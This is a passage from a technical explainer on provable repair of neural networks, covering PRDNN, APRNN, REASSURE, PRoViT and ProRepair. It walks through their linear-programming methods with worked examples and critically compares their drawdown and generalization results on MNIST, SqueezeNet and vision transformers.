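Tao and colleagues used the lookup function in an experiment with two generalization sets, one made from new images and one from new distortions of the repaired images. The network was the MNIST 9 × 100 classifier. They took the first five foggy eights that it misclassified and rotated each by −30°, −20°, −10°, 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°. The seven versions v₁, …, v₇ of one digit are the corners of a polytope in the 784-dimensional space of images. The polytope contains every weighted average

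λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λ₇v₇, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The repair had to make the network classify everything in all five polytopes as an "8".

A weighted average of two rotated images superimposes them instead of producing an image rotated by an angle in between. For example, averaging an "8" at 0° with the same "8" at 10° gives two faint, overlapping eights, not an "8" rotated by 5°. The proof therefore covers the seven listed angles and a great many blends of those images, but not the intermediate rotations that an engineer would care about, which have to be tested.

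The generalization set S₁ contains other foggy eights that the network misclassified, rotated by the same seven angles. Before the repair, the network classified 36.53% of S₁ correctly, because rotating a misclassified digit sometimes brings it back to the correct class. The set S₂ contains the five repaired digits at angles between −30° and 30°, in one-degree steps, and accuracy on it before the repair was 35.77%. S₂ almost certainly excludes the seven repaired angles, although its description doesn't specify this. The lookup function gained no accuracy on S₂, as it would have if the set included any repaired images. The drawdown set was the clean MNIST test set.

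Only APRNN and the lookup function could repair the full polytopes. PRDNN handles flat, two-dimensional regions, so Tao and colleagues approximated the polytopes for it with 3,187 two-dimensional linear regions, sampled from triangles whose corners are any three of a digit's seven versions. REASSURE didn't finish repairing this approximation within a day. They then gave it 500 faulty linear regions, each represented by a single point, and ran APRNN on the same 500 points.

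| Tool | Repair set | Time | Drawdown | Gain on S₁ (other images) | Gain on S₂ (new angles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | five polytopes | 59 s | −0.07 | 60.98 | 63.53 |
| Lookup function | five polytopes | almost none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRDNN | 3,187 flat regions | 3,834 s | −0.07 | 53.97 | 61.5 |
| APRNN | 500 points | 88 s | 0 | 48.85 | 52.31 |
| REASSURE | 500 points | 9,958 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

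APRNN's full repair brought accuracy to 97.51% on S₁ and 99.30% on S₂, and the repaired network correctly classified a net seven more clean digits than before. PRDNN was nearly as accurate on the new angles but further behind on the other images. Its repaired network still violated the original specification inside the polytopes, because the sampled regions cover only part of them.

The fairest comparison in the table is between REASSURE and APRNN on the same 500 points, where APRNN generalized much better. REASSURE's patches act only in and just around the 500 repaired linear regions, and evidently they changed the answer on very few test images, if any. Between the two APRNN runs, repairing whole polytopes gained about 12 points more on S₁ and 11 more on S₂ than repairing sampled points. This suggests that a broader specification helps a repair generalize, though the runs also used different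 layer settings, which may account for some of the difference. PRDNN's lower figures are harder to explain because it received a different repair set. Tao and his coauthors ran every tool themselves, including their own reimplementation of PRDNN, and all the results are based on only five digits.

Both generalization sets consist entirely of eights, so a network that answered "8" to every image would score 100% on both. The clean test set would reveal that fault, but not if the network answered "8" only to foggy images. Nothing suggests that APRNN's repair worked this way, but the published figures cannot rule it out. Testing the repaired network on foggy images of the other nine digits would show whether it did.

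### The share of failures fixed

A gain can never exceed the network's error rate before the repair. On S₁ the network was wrong on 63.47% of images, so 63.47 points was the most any tool could gain, and APRNN gained 60.98. Dividing one by the other gives a more informative number:

share of failures fixed = generalization gain / (1 − accuracy before repair)

For APRNN on S₁ this is 60.98 / 63.47, or about 96%. The other shares, calculated in the same way from the published gains, are:

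| Tool and repair set | Share fixed on S₁ | Share fixed on S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| APRNN, five polytopes | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| PRDNN, 3,187 flat regions | 85.0% | 95.7% |
| APRNN, 500 points | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| REASSURE, 500 points | 0% | 0% |

Within one test set, the share of failures fixed ranks the tools in the same order as the gain in accuracy, but the share matters when starting accuracies differ. APRNN's repair of 500 points gained 48.85 percentage points on S₁, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of 100 fog lines gained 46.0 on foggy digits. But the fog-line network started at 19.5% and could gain at most 80.5 percentage points, so its repair fixed 57% of the failures, while APRNN's fixed 77%. The share removes the advantage of starting from a worse network, but it does not correct for the difference between the tasks.

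If a paper gives only a rough starting accuracy, we can still calculate a range for the share of failures fixed. Tao and colleagues report that their MNIST networks scored "under 20%" on the 9,000 foggy digits. A gain of 31.53 points therefore means that the repair fixed between 31.5% of the failures (if the network started at zero) and 39.4% (if it started at 20%). They report no starting accuracy for the foggy photographs. VGG19 probably already classified many of the images correctly at severities 1 and 2, so its gain of 23 points probably represents more than 23% of the failures, but the exact share is unknown.

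The share has two weaknesses. First, like drawdown, it is a net figure, so inputs the repair breaks offset inputs it fixes. This hardly matters for APRNN on S₁, where only 2.49% of the set was wrong after the repair. The repair can have broken no more than that, so the true share of original failures fixed lies between 96.1% and 100%. The range is much wider for a repair that leaves many errors. Second, the share is erratic when there are few failures to fix. If the network already scores 96% on a set, a change of 0.4 points is a tenth of all failures, and sampling error alone could produce much of it.

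### One word for two numbers

Papers on repair use "generalization" for two quantities. Tao and colleagues use it to mean the gain in accuracy on the generalization set after repair. Ma and colleagues, who developed ProRepair, report the repaired network's accuracy on that set as generalization. Subtracting the original network's accuracy on the same set converts their figures to gains.

Their results for fog on an MNIST network with six layers of 100 units show the difference. The original network scored 23.20%.

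| Tool | Reported "generalization" | Gain | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 81.93% | 58.73 points | 76.5% |
| APRNN | 56.21% | 33.01 points | 43.0% |
| PRDNN | 30.03% | 6.83 points | 8.9% |
| REASSURE | 23.20% | 0 points | 0% |

Reading the second column as gains would credit REASSURE with 23 points when it changed nothing, and PRDNN with more than four times its actual gain. Comparing ProRepair's 81.93 with the 31.53 that APRNN gained in the 2023 experiment would be equally misleading, and those two results also come from different networks.

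Ma and colleagues mix two measures of generalization in one paragraph. Summarizing all the corruption results, they report "nearly 0%" for REASSURE, 67.2% for PRDNN and 71.8% for APRNN, but the first figure is a gain in accuracy and the other two are accuracies after repair. Reporting accuracy after repair makes a repair look especially good when the corruptions are simple. On the six-layer network, PRDNN's accuracy averaged 76.71% over fifteen kinds of corruption, compared with 75.26% for the unrepaired network.

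The two conventions agree when every input in the set was wrong before the repair, as in the aircraft tests. Otherwise, a single percentage is ambiguous. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, report "generalization of up to 95.93%" on full datasets for a tool that reduces discrimination between individuals. To compare that figure with a gain, a reader needs to know which quantity it is and, if it is a rate after repair, the rate before. Publishing the accuracy before and after repair avoids the problem, since anyone can then compute the gain and the share.

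### Shared source images

Researchers make corrupted images from clean ones, so images in different test sets often have a common source. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that the 10,000 foggy digits in their generalization set were made from the 10,000 clean digits in their drawdown set, so drawdown and gain are measured on the same handwriting. If that handwriting is unusually neat, both results will look better than they would on other people's writing, and agreement between them doesn't rule this out. The pairing also lets a tester check, for each digit, whether the repair fixed the foggy version at the expense of the clean one, but the published results don't use it this way.

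Links between the repair set and the drawdown set are usually less serious. In the 2023 fog experiment, the drawdown set includes the clean originals of the 100 repaired images. A repair that makes the network recognize a foggy "7" will probably help it keep recognizing the clean original. The repair is therefore less likely to cause errors on these images than on others, but they are only 1% of the set.

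A common source matters most when it connects the repair set to the generalization set. The rotated eights show by how much. All three repairs that generalized did better on new angles of the repaired digits than on other digits, and for PRDNN the difference was large: 95.7% of failures fixed, against 85.0%. Versions of one image also tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of separate images. The usual correction divides the number of images by

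1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions of each source image and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ were 0.5, the 200 foggy photographs, four versions each of 50 originals, would be worth 80 independent ones. S₂ has at most 305 images, 61 angles for each of five digits, and would be worth about ten.

Sometimes the same image ends up in both the repair set and the generalization set. Ma and colleagues divide the 10,000 images for each corruption into 1,000 for repair and 9,000 for generalization, and draw 100 failures from the first part. On the six-layer network, REASSURE, which behaves here much like a lookup table, gained no generalization accuracy for ten of the fifteen corruptions. It gained slightly for the five on which the original network was already most accurate, where 1,000 images would normally contain fewer than 100 failures. The clearest case is "identity",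 which leaves the digits unaltered. The network misclassifies 371 of the 10,000 clean digits, and the reported accuracy puts 331 of these in the generalization part. That leaves only 40 for repair, 60 fewer than the 100 needed. REASSURE's gain of 0.67 points also comes to 60 images, as expected if the missing failures were taken from the generalization part.

The missing failures probably came from the generalization part. That doesn't explain why REASSURE's reported accuracy on the clean test set did not change, since repairing 100 clean digits should also have raised it by a full point. The gains are too small to affect the comparison between tools.

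Testers can prevent both problems by dividing the source images before corrupting any of them. Each original goes into the repair set, the drawdown set or the generalization set, along with all its foggy, rotated or otherwise altered versions. New distortions of the repaired images are still worth testing, since a camera may well capture the same sign in heavier fog, but testers should report those results in a separate column from the results for new images.

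## Repairing one layer by linear programming

Linear programming can find the smallest weight change that meets a specification if the outputs depend linearly on the weights. In a ReLU network they do not, because changing a weight also moves the point where a unit switches on. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, avoids this problem with two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for a given input. The value copy computes the output. Each of its units outputs its weighted sum, even if negative, when the matching unit in the activation copy is on, and zero otherwise.

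Before the repair, the two copies are identical, so together they give exactly the same outputs as the original network. The repair then edits one layer of the value copy and leaves the activation copy unchanged, so no edit can switch a unit on or off.

The same construction works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. A unit in the value copy then uses the tangent to the function at the sum that the activation copy computes. Pointwise repair is therefore possible for nearly any network, but region repair requires an activation function made of straight pieces.

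### How a weight change spreads

Suppose the repair changes one layer's weight matrix from W to W + ΔW. Let v(x) be the numbers that enter this layer when the input is x. Let M(x) be the matrix that carries a change in the layer's sums through to the outputs. It is the product of the later weight matrices, with zeros in place of the units that are off. Neither v(x) nor M(x) depends on ΔW, because the earlier layers stay the same and the activation copy fixes which units are on. The layer's sums change by ΔW·v(x), so the outputs change by

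N′(x) − N(x) = M(x) · ΔW · v(x)

If we write the entries of ΔW as one long column Δ, the same equation becomes

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

The Jacobian J(x) has a row for each output and a column for each weight in the layer. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one weight. In an ordinary network this equation is reliable only for small changes, but in the two-copy network it is exact for changes of any size. A requirement on the outputs therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ. For a digit classifier, each image contributes nine inequalities, which require the right digit to score higher than each of the wrong ones. A standard solver then finds the smallest Δ that satisfies all the inequalities.

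The equation holds at every input, including those that the linear program doesn't constrain. An input that resembles a repaired one has a similar v(x) and mostly the same units on, so its outputs move by a similar amount, which is how a repair generalizes. But the outputs for a clean digit that activates some of the same units also move, whether or not the digit needed correcting, and this causes drawdown.

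The connection is easiest to see for a single repaired input x₀ and the last layer of the network. If the outputs at x₀ have to move by a vector a, and the size of ΔW is the sum of its squared entries, the smallest change moves the outputs at any other input x by

a · (v(x₀)·v(x)) / (v(x₀)·v(x₀))

An input with the same v(x) as x₀ gets the whole correction, and an input that shares no active units with x₀ gets none. Most inputs fall in between. When ReLU units feed the last layer, the overlap v(x₀)·v(x) is never negative because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the output for nearly every input moves at least slightly in the direction of the correction. PRDNN minimizes other norms, for which the solution is less simple, but the repair's effect on an input still depends on v(x).

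Small weight changes can cause a large change in the outputs. If 100 units with a value of 2 feed into another unit, and each of the 100 weights changes by 0.01, that unit's sum can change by as much as 2. Later layers may enlarge this change.

Large weight changes can also do very little damage. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited networks directly, sometimes writing weights as large as 20 million. A search of about 20 million further inputs per repair found no broken inputs for 12 of the 16 repairs and one broken input each for two others. However, every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

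### A repair worked by hand

Sotoudeh and Thakur demonstrate the method on a network with one input x and three ReLU units. The first unit, h₁, is on only when x is negative. For other inputs the network is

- h₂ = ReLU(x)
- h₃ = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = −h₂ + h₃

The output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is now −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is now −1. The repair may change the weights into h₁, h₂ and h₃ by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, and the bias of h₃ by Δ₄. Only h₂ is on at 0.5, while h₂ and h₃ are both on at 1.5, so

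- N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂
- N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The requirement at 0.5 means that Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. With Δ₂ = 0.6, the requirement at 1.5 becomes 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7. Changing Δ₃ alone meets this with the smallest total change, because each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 to the left side and each unit of Δ₄ adds only 1. The smallest repair in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes, is therefore Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133, with the other two at zero. The repaired outputs are exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

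Simple arithmetic gives the effect on every other input:

| Input | Change in output |
|---|---|
| below 0 (for example, −0.5) | none |
| between 0 and 1 | −0.6x |
| above 1 | −0.6x + 1.133x = 0.533x |

The repaired network's output jumps at x = 1. Just below that point, the repair lowers the output from −1 to −1.6, and just above it, the repair raises the output to about −0.47. The original network has no such jump, because the sum in h₃ is zero where the unit switches on. In the repaired value copy that sum is 2.133x − 1, which equals 1.133 when the activation copy switches the unit on. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of 1 therefore get very different outputs, and checking only the two listed points would not reveal the jump.

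An engineer cannot avoid the jump by copying the new weights into an ordinary network. Unit h₃ would then switch on at about x = 0.47 instead of 1, and the output at 0.5 would be −0.73, which violates the specification.

Region repair uses the same equations. Edits to the value copy don't move the boundaries between linear regions, so PRDNN can cut the specified region along those boundaries and repair the corners of the pieces. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and PRDNN lists 1 twice, once for the piece on each side, because the repaired output may jump there. The smallest repair changes one weight, with Δ₂ = −0.2. This time the output doesn't jump, because h₂ is active on both sides of the boundary.

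### SqueezeNet and the adversarial photographs

In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur tested pointwise repair on SqueezeNet, cut down to nine classes. The unrepaired network classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary validation photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 natural adversarial examples from the same classes. They repaired the network using 100, 200, 400 and all 752 of these adversarial examples, trying each of ten layers in turn. As a baseline, they fine-tuned all the weights in batches of 2 or 16 images until the network classified every image in the repair set correctly. Both methods reached full efficacy whenever they produced a repair.

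| Images repaired | PRDNN, best layer | PRDNN, worst layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

The figures are drawdowns in percentage points. At the best layer, PRDNN lost between 1.1 and 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 to 15.4 for fine-tuning. With all 752 images repaired, PRDNN's drawdown is about 8 points lower than that of the better fine-tuning setting. This is a difference of 40 of the 500 test images, which is too large to be sampling error. But the researchers picked the best layer by its drawdown on the same test images, so the PRDNN figures somewhat understate its drawdown.

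Sotoudeh and Thakur credit the low drawdown to the guarantee that the weight change is minimal. But each repair in the worst-layer column was also the smallest possible change to its layer, and one of them reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 34.8%. Drawdown was much higher in the early layers than in the late ones, so the choice of layer mattered far more than minimality. Minimality may still help within a given layer, but testing that would require comparing the minimal repair with a larger repair of the same layer.

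The choice of layer also affects the running time. Repairing the best layer for 752 images took eight and a half minutes, while the two fine-tuning runs took 1 hour 22 minutes and 2 hours 33 minutes. Finding the best layer required repairing all of them, which took 4 hours 10 minutes in sequence or 1 hour 26 minutes in parallel.

The cautious form of fine-tuning, which changes only one layer, had no drawdown but left most of the repair set wrong.

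### Fog lines on MNIST

The second 2021 experiment also measured generalization. The network was a three-layer MNIST classifier, and the repair set consisted of 10 to 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to its foggy version. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the second and third layers in separate runs. They left out the first because it takes all 784 pixels as input, so repairing it would add too many variables to the linear program. For fine-tuning, they sampled as many points from the lines as PRDNN had corners, up to 16,024 for 100 lines, and tried two learning rates.

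Each entry below gives the drawdown followed by the generalization gain, both in percentage points.

| Lines | PRDNN, layer 2 | PRDNN, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | did not finish | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

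Fine-tuning at the higher rate did very badly. With 50 lines it got stuck, and the researchers stopped it after 1,000 passes through the data, when the network was close to guessing. At the lower rate, fine-tuning with 25 lines or more beat the layer 3 repair on both gain and drawdown. With 100 lines, it gained 60.0 points against 46.0 and lost 3.2 points against 5.9. The layer 2 repair had slightly less drawdown, at 2.4 points, but its gain was 17 points lower than fine-tuning's. Calculated from the starting accuracy of 19.5%, fine-tuning corrected about 75% of the foggy digits the network had been getting wrong, layer 3 about 57% and layer 2 about 53%.

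Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning as generalizing slightly better in some cases, but with higher drawdown. That understates its generalization at the lower learning rate, and the claim of higher drawdown is wrong for layer 3. They also stress how sensitive fine-tuning is to its settings, which the table confirms. But an engineer who tried both rates would see from the clean test images which run had failed. The run that got stuck took almost half an hour, while each of the other seven took about three seconds or less. A comparison that uses the better of PRDNN's layers should also use the better of fine-tuning's learning rates.

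With only 10 lines in the repair set, PRDNN's layer 2 repair had lower drawdown and higher gain than either fine-tuning run. PRDNN also proves that the repaired network is correct at every point on every line, whereas the fine-tuned networks are known to be correct only at the sampled points. The paper does not report how many errors remained between those points, so it is hard to judge how much the proof adds.

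The cautious form of fine-tuning lost at most 1.9 points on these lines and gained at most 17.9. It got at most 71.3% of its repair points right.

Repairing layer 2 took almost 11 minutes for 100 lines, compared with 18 seconds for layer 3 and 1.6 seconds for fine-tuning at the lower rate. Layer 2 has about ten times as many weights as layer 3, and the solver accounted for 95% of the time.

### Choosing the layer, the constraints and the norm

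PRDNN has no learning rate, but the engineer still has to make several other choices, the most important of which is which layer to repair. Late layers were safest in SqueezeNet, but on MNIST, repairing the last layer caused two to four times as much drawdown as repairing the one before it. In an aircraft network, only the last layer could be repaired. Ma and colleagues later argued for changing early layers. No simple rule covers these cases, so the practical approach is to try several layers and compare the results.

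The engineer can also add inputs that the network already classifies correctly. Each one adds inequalities that keep its label correct after the repair, and these rule out some of the weight changes that would harm similar inputs. The 2021 repair sets contained such inputs. The network already classified nearly a fifth of the adversarial photographs correctly, and every fog line has a clean digit at one end. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not repeat the repairs without these inputs, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Extra inputs make the linear program larger and can leave it without a solution. They also become part of the repair set, so they no longer belong in the drawdown set.

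The last choice is which norm to minimize. Minimizing the ℓ₁ norm tends to concentrate the repair in a few weights, while minimizing the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest single change, spreads it over many. In the one-input example, the smallest ℓ∞ repair is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = Δ₄ = 0.68. It changes the output at x = 2 by 0.84, compared with 1.07 for the ℓ₁ repair, but the jump at x = 1 grows from 1.13 to 1.36. The ℓ∞ norm also doesn't penalize a Δ₁ of magnitude up to 0.68, so a solver could alter the outputs at negative inputs for no benefit. Neither norm measures the damage directly, and which does less harm depends on which inputs matter.

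### Keeping a single network

A network repaired by PRDNN is no longer an ordinary network, so software that expects one needs adapting. APRNN (Tao et al., 2023) changes only the weights and biases of the existing network. To keep the problem linear, it adds inequalities that hold units on or off at the repaired inputs.

The method first runs a reference point, usually the faulty input itself, through the original network and records which units are on. The repair must keep the sums in those units at or above zero and the sums in the others below zero. Units that are on then pass their sums through unchanged and the others output zero, so the network's outputs are again linear in the weights of one layer. The biases of that layer and all later ones can also change, because a bias is only added to a sum. Changing the weights of two layers at once would multiply unknowns together, making the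 problem nonlinear. Tao and colleagues minimize both the changes in the outputs at the repaired inputs and the changes in the weights and biases.

In the one-input example, suppose the repair may change the same four numbers in an ordinary network but must keep h₃ off at x = 0.5 and on at x = 1.5. The smallest ℓ₁ repair, worked out by hand, is then Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1. The absolute values of the changes add up to 1.9, compared with 1.73 for PRDNN, so the extra conditions make the repair slightly larger, but the output has no jump. The unit h₃ now switches on at x = 0.5 instead of 1, and the output rises steadily from there. This changes the output for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where h₃ used to be off. At x = 1, for example, the output goes from −1 to −0.5.

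For region repair, APRNN moves the boundaries between linear regions so that none cuts through the specified region, instead of splitting the region along them. In the toy network from the opening section, h₂ switches on at x = 2. Suppose the output must lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two ends is not enough. Tao and colleagues give a repair where the output is acceptable at both ends but reaches 0.53 at x = 2. So APRNN first changes the weight into h₂ from 1 to 0.75 and its bias from −2 to −2.25, which moves the switching point to 3, and makes a smaller change to h₃. The network is then linear over the whole interval, and a second linear program corrects the two ends by changing the final layer.

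This avoids listing linear regions, but the repaired network must be linear throughout the region, even if the original network's nonlinearity there was useful.

APRNN also handles much larger networks. Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152 and VGG19 on 50 natural adversarial examples, taking about an hour or less for each network, with drawdowns of 1.33 and 0.72 points on 50,000 validation images. Their reimplementation of PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks. These results don't show which method does less damage. The drawdowns are lower than those for SqueezeNet, but the repair sets were smaller and the networks kept all 1,000 classes.

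### When the linear program has no solution

A linear program can fail even though some repair of the network exists. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs to the toy network. The output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. It must therefore rise by at least 0.1 between the first two inputs and not rise between the last two. All three inputs lie in one linear region, where the output is a straight line, so it cannot do both. PRDNN cannot separate the inputs, because its activation copy keeps them in the same region.

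APRNN also fails if each input serves as its own reference point. But if the reference point for 2.5 is 1.5, APRNN keeps h₂ off at 2.5, as it is at 1.5 in the original network. This puts a boundary between 2.5 and the other two inputs, and APRNN finds a repair. A failure therefore proves only that no repair exists with the chosen pattern of on and off units. When the repair set held all 752 adversarial photographs, PRDNN proved that two of SqueezeNet's ten layers had no repair within its two-copy construction, and it ran out of time on a third.

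Too few weights can also make the problem infeasible. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class, so a two-class network has only two rows to satisfy every input in the repair set. *WARP* (2026), which describes a provable repair method for language-processing transformers, gives this as the reason for editing the second-to-last layer, whose size depends on the network's width and not on the number of classes. More weights don't help if two inputs need different labels but reach the layer with the same v(x), because they will still produce the same output. The repair then has to change an earlier layer.

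### The last layer of a vision transformer

The last layer of a typical classifier has no activation function after it, so repairing it requires no second copy or conditions on the units. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PRoViT, a tool that repairs this layer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them through several layers before a final linear layer scores the classes. APRNN's conditions on units cannot handle the operations in the earlier layers.

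Even for the last layer, the usual linear program becomes very large when there are 1,000 classes. PRoViT changes only the weights for classes that occur in the repair set. If four of the 1,000 classes occur there, this reduces the number of variables by a factor of 250. PRoViT requires the correct class to score higher than the other edited classes and higher than the best score in the original network. On a repair set of 700 images from 14 classes, PRoViT took 261 seconds and the usual program took 28,115 seconds, with almost the same drawdown and generalization. With more than 700 images, the usual program ran out of memory.

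PRoViT can also fine-tune the last layer until the network classifies every repair image correctly, or fine-tune it for one round and then complete the repair with the linear program. In the main experiment, Nawas and colleagues used 2,000 repair images from four classes, altered with artificial fog, frost, snow or brightness and small rotations. They compared the last-layer repairs with fine-tuning the whole network, then tried the last-layer repairs on two older convolutional networks. Each entry again gives drawdown and generalization gain.

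| Network | All layers, fine-tuning | Last layer, linear program | Last layer, fine-tuning | Last layer, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 76.8 / 24.7 | 0.01 / 43.8 | 0.2 / 53.4 | 0.08 / 49.1 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 81.5 / 36.2 | −0.01 / 44.8 | 0.3 / 54.3 | −0.01 / 50.0 |
| ResNet152 | not tested | 11.3 / 52.9 | 77.9 / 56.6 | 77.9 / 55.9 |
| VGG19 | not tested | 1.0 / 50.1 | 56.0 / 52.9 | 46.0 / 52.7 |

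For the transformers, the combined method keeps most of the gain from fine-tuning, with a drawdown below 0.1 points. Its advantage grows with the size of the repair set. At 10,000 images from 20 classes, the drawdown was 3.2 to 4.3 points for fine-tuning the last layer and 0.6 to 0.7 for the combined method, which also had slightly higher gains.

The comparison with fine-tuning the whole network is less informative. That baseline was trained on images from only four classes, with nothing to preserve performance on the other 996, so, as one would expect, it severely damaged the network. Mixing in some ordinary images would have made the test fairer.

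The generalization gains also need some caution, as the ResNet152 row shows. Fine-tuning its last layer left the network classifying only 196 of the 50,000 validation images correctly, about 0.4%. The four repaired classes have 200 images in that set, so the network was probably giving one of those four labels to almost every image. Its generalization accuracy still rose by 56.6 points, because the generalization set contains only images from the repaired classes. The transformers' low drawdown rules out such a collapse on clean photographs. But nobody tested foggy or snowy photographs of the other 996 classes. The correct label's score is often low on such photographs, so a repaired label's score could more easily exceed it.

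With 100 to 400 classes in the repair set, the linear program gained only 5 to 9 points. Part of the earlier gain may have come from favoring a few labels, but these repairs also used five images per class instead of 500, which alone could explain the smaller gain.

Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers and works poorly on other architectures. That conclusion holds for ResNet152, where even the linear program lost 11 to 21 points, and for fine-tuning on both convolutional networks. It is too strong for the linear program on VGG19, which lost only 1.0 to 1.9 points across all the repair sets. They leave the cause to future work. One possible cause, which the experiments do not test, is the overlap between images in v(x). The final layer of ResNet152 receives averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so a correction for one image tends to push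 the others in the same direction. In a vision transformer, the final layer's inputs can be positive or negative, so much of the effect on unrelated images could cancel.

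## Adding a patch that acts only in one region

Fu and Li's repair tool, REASSURE, adds a patch network h to the original network f, so the repaired network computes f(x) + h(x). This avoids changing weights that other inputs use.

### Finding the region and the correction

Fu and Li illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and one output, which must stay between 0 and 2:

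- z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1
- z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂
- f = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6, which is too high. Both units are on at this point, so its linear region is the part of the square where z₁ and z₂ are at least zero. Throughout this region f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. In a larger network, every ReLU unit also contributes an inequality, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of them.

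REASSURE next finds an affine correction, p(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + d, that brings the output within bounds everywhere in the region. Among all such corrections, it looks for the one whose largest absolute value in the region is smallest. Since f and p are both affine there, checking the corners is enough, and the search becomes a linear program.

The paper's solution is p = −x₁/2 − x₂/2, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) from 2.6 to 1.7. But checking all four corners shows that this correction is slightly wrong:

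| Corner | Original output | With −x₁/2 − x₂/2 | With 0.25 − 1.25x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

The printed correction pushes the output below zero in a small triangle near the first corner, about 2.6% of the region, where the original network was correct. The linear program that Fu and Li describe would reject this correction, so the error is in the example rather than the method. The last column shows a correction that works. Both corrections have a largest change of 1, and no repair can have a smaller one, because the output at (1, 1) has to fall from 3 to at most 2.

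Listing corners is impractical for images, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of inequalities. Fu and Li avoid listing them by using linear programming duality. The largest value of p over the region equals the smallest value of a second linear program, in which the unknown coefficients of p appear only linearly. The solver can therefore handle the whole problem as a single linear program whose size depends on the number of inequalities.

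### Confining the correction

The correction p is defined everywhere, so adding it directly would change outputs across the whole square. REASSURE limits where p acts with a support network g, which equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it.

The support network contains a ramp for each inequality. The ramp is 1 where the inequality holds and falls linearly, with a slope set by the parameter γ, to 0 where the inequality fails by 1/γ or more. The example has four inequalities, two from the units and two from the edges of the square, so the ramps add up to 4 inside the region. Subtracting 3 and replacing negative results with zero gives g.

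Multiplying p by g would be the natural next step, but a ReLU network cannot multiply two varying quantities exactly. Fu and Li use this combination instead:

h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

K is a constant at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input domain. Inside the region, g = 1, so K cancels and h = p. Where g = 0, neither ReLU has a positive input, so h = 0.

With K = 1 and γ = 10, the working correction in the example has its full value of −0.875 at (0.9, 0.05), on the edge of the region. At (0.9, 0.04), just outside the region, z₁ is −0.02, g is 0.8 and the correction shrinks to −0.675. At (0.9, 0), the correction is zero.

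The repaired network is therefore continuous, unlike one repaired by PRDNN, whose output can jump. But a large γ confines the whole change to a very thin margin. With γ = 1,000, the correction above would disappear over a hundredth of the distance, and two nearly identical inputs could still get very different outputs.

When several faulty regions are far enough apart, REASSURE adds their patches together. Neighboring regions share a boundary, where both patches would apply and overcorrect. If the first region needs a correction of −1 and the second −3, REASSURE instead applies −1 to both regions and a further −2 to the second.

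### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and Li prove three results about a patch on a region A:

- Locality: for large enough γ, the output stays exactly the same in every linear region that does not touch A.
- Limited side effects: for large enough γ, a neighboring region that satisfied the specification before the repair still satisfies it afterward.
- Minimality: for large enough γ, no repair that satisfies the specification and is linear on A has a smaller maximum change in output over the whole input domain.

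The locality result is much stronger than anything available for weight changes. However, the theorems establish only that a large enough γ exists, without giving a formula for it, and Fu and Li leave finding a lower bound to future work. An engineer who picks a value therefore cannot assume that it is large enough for the theorems to apply.

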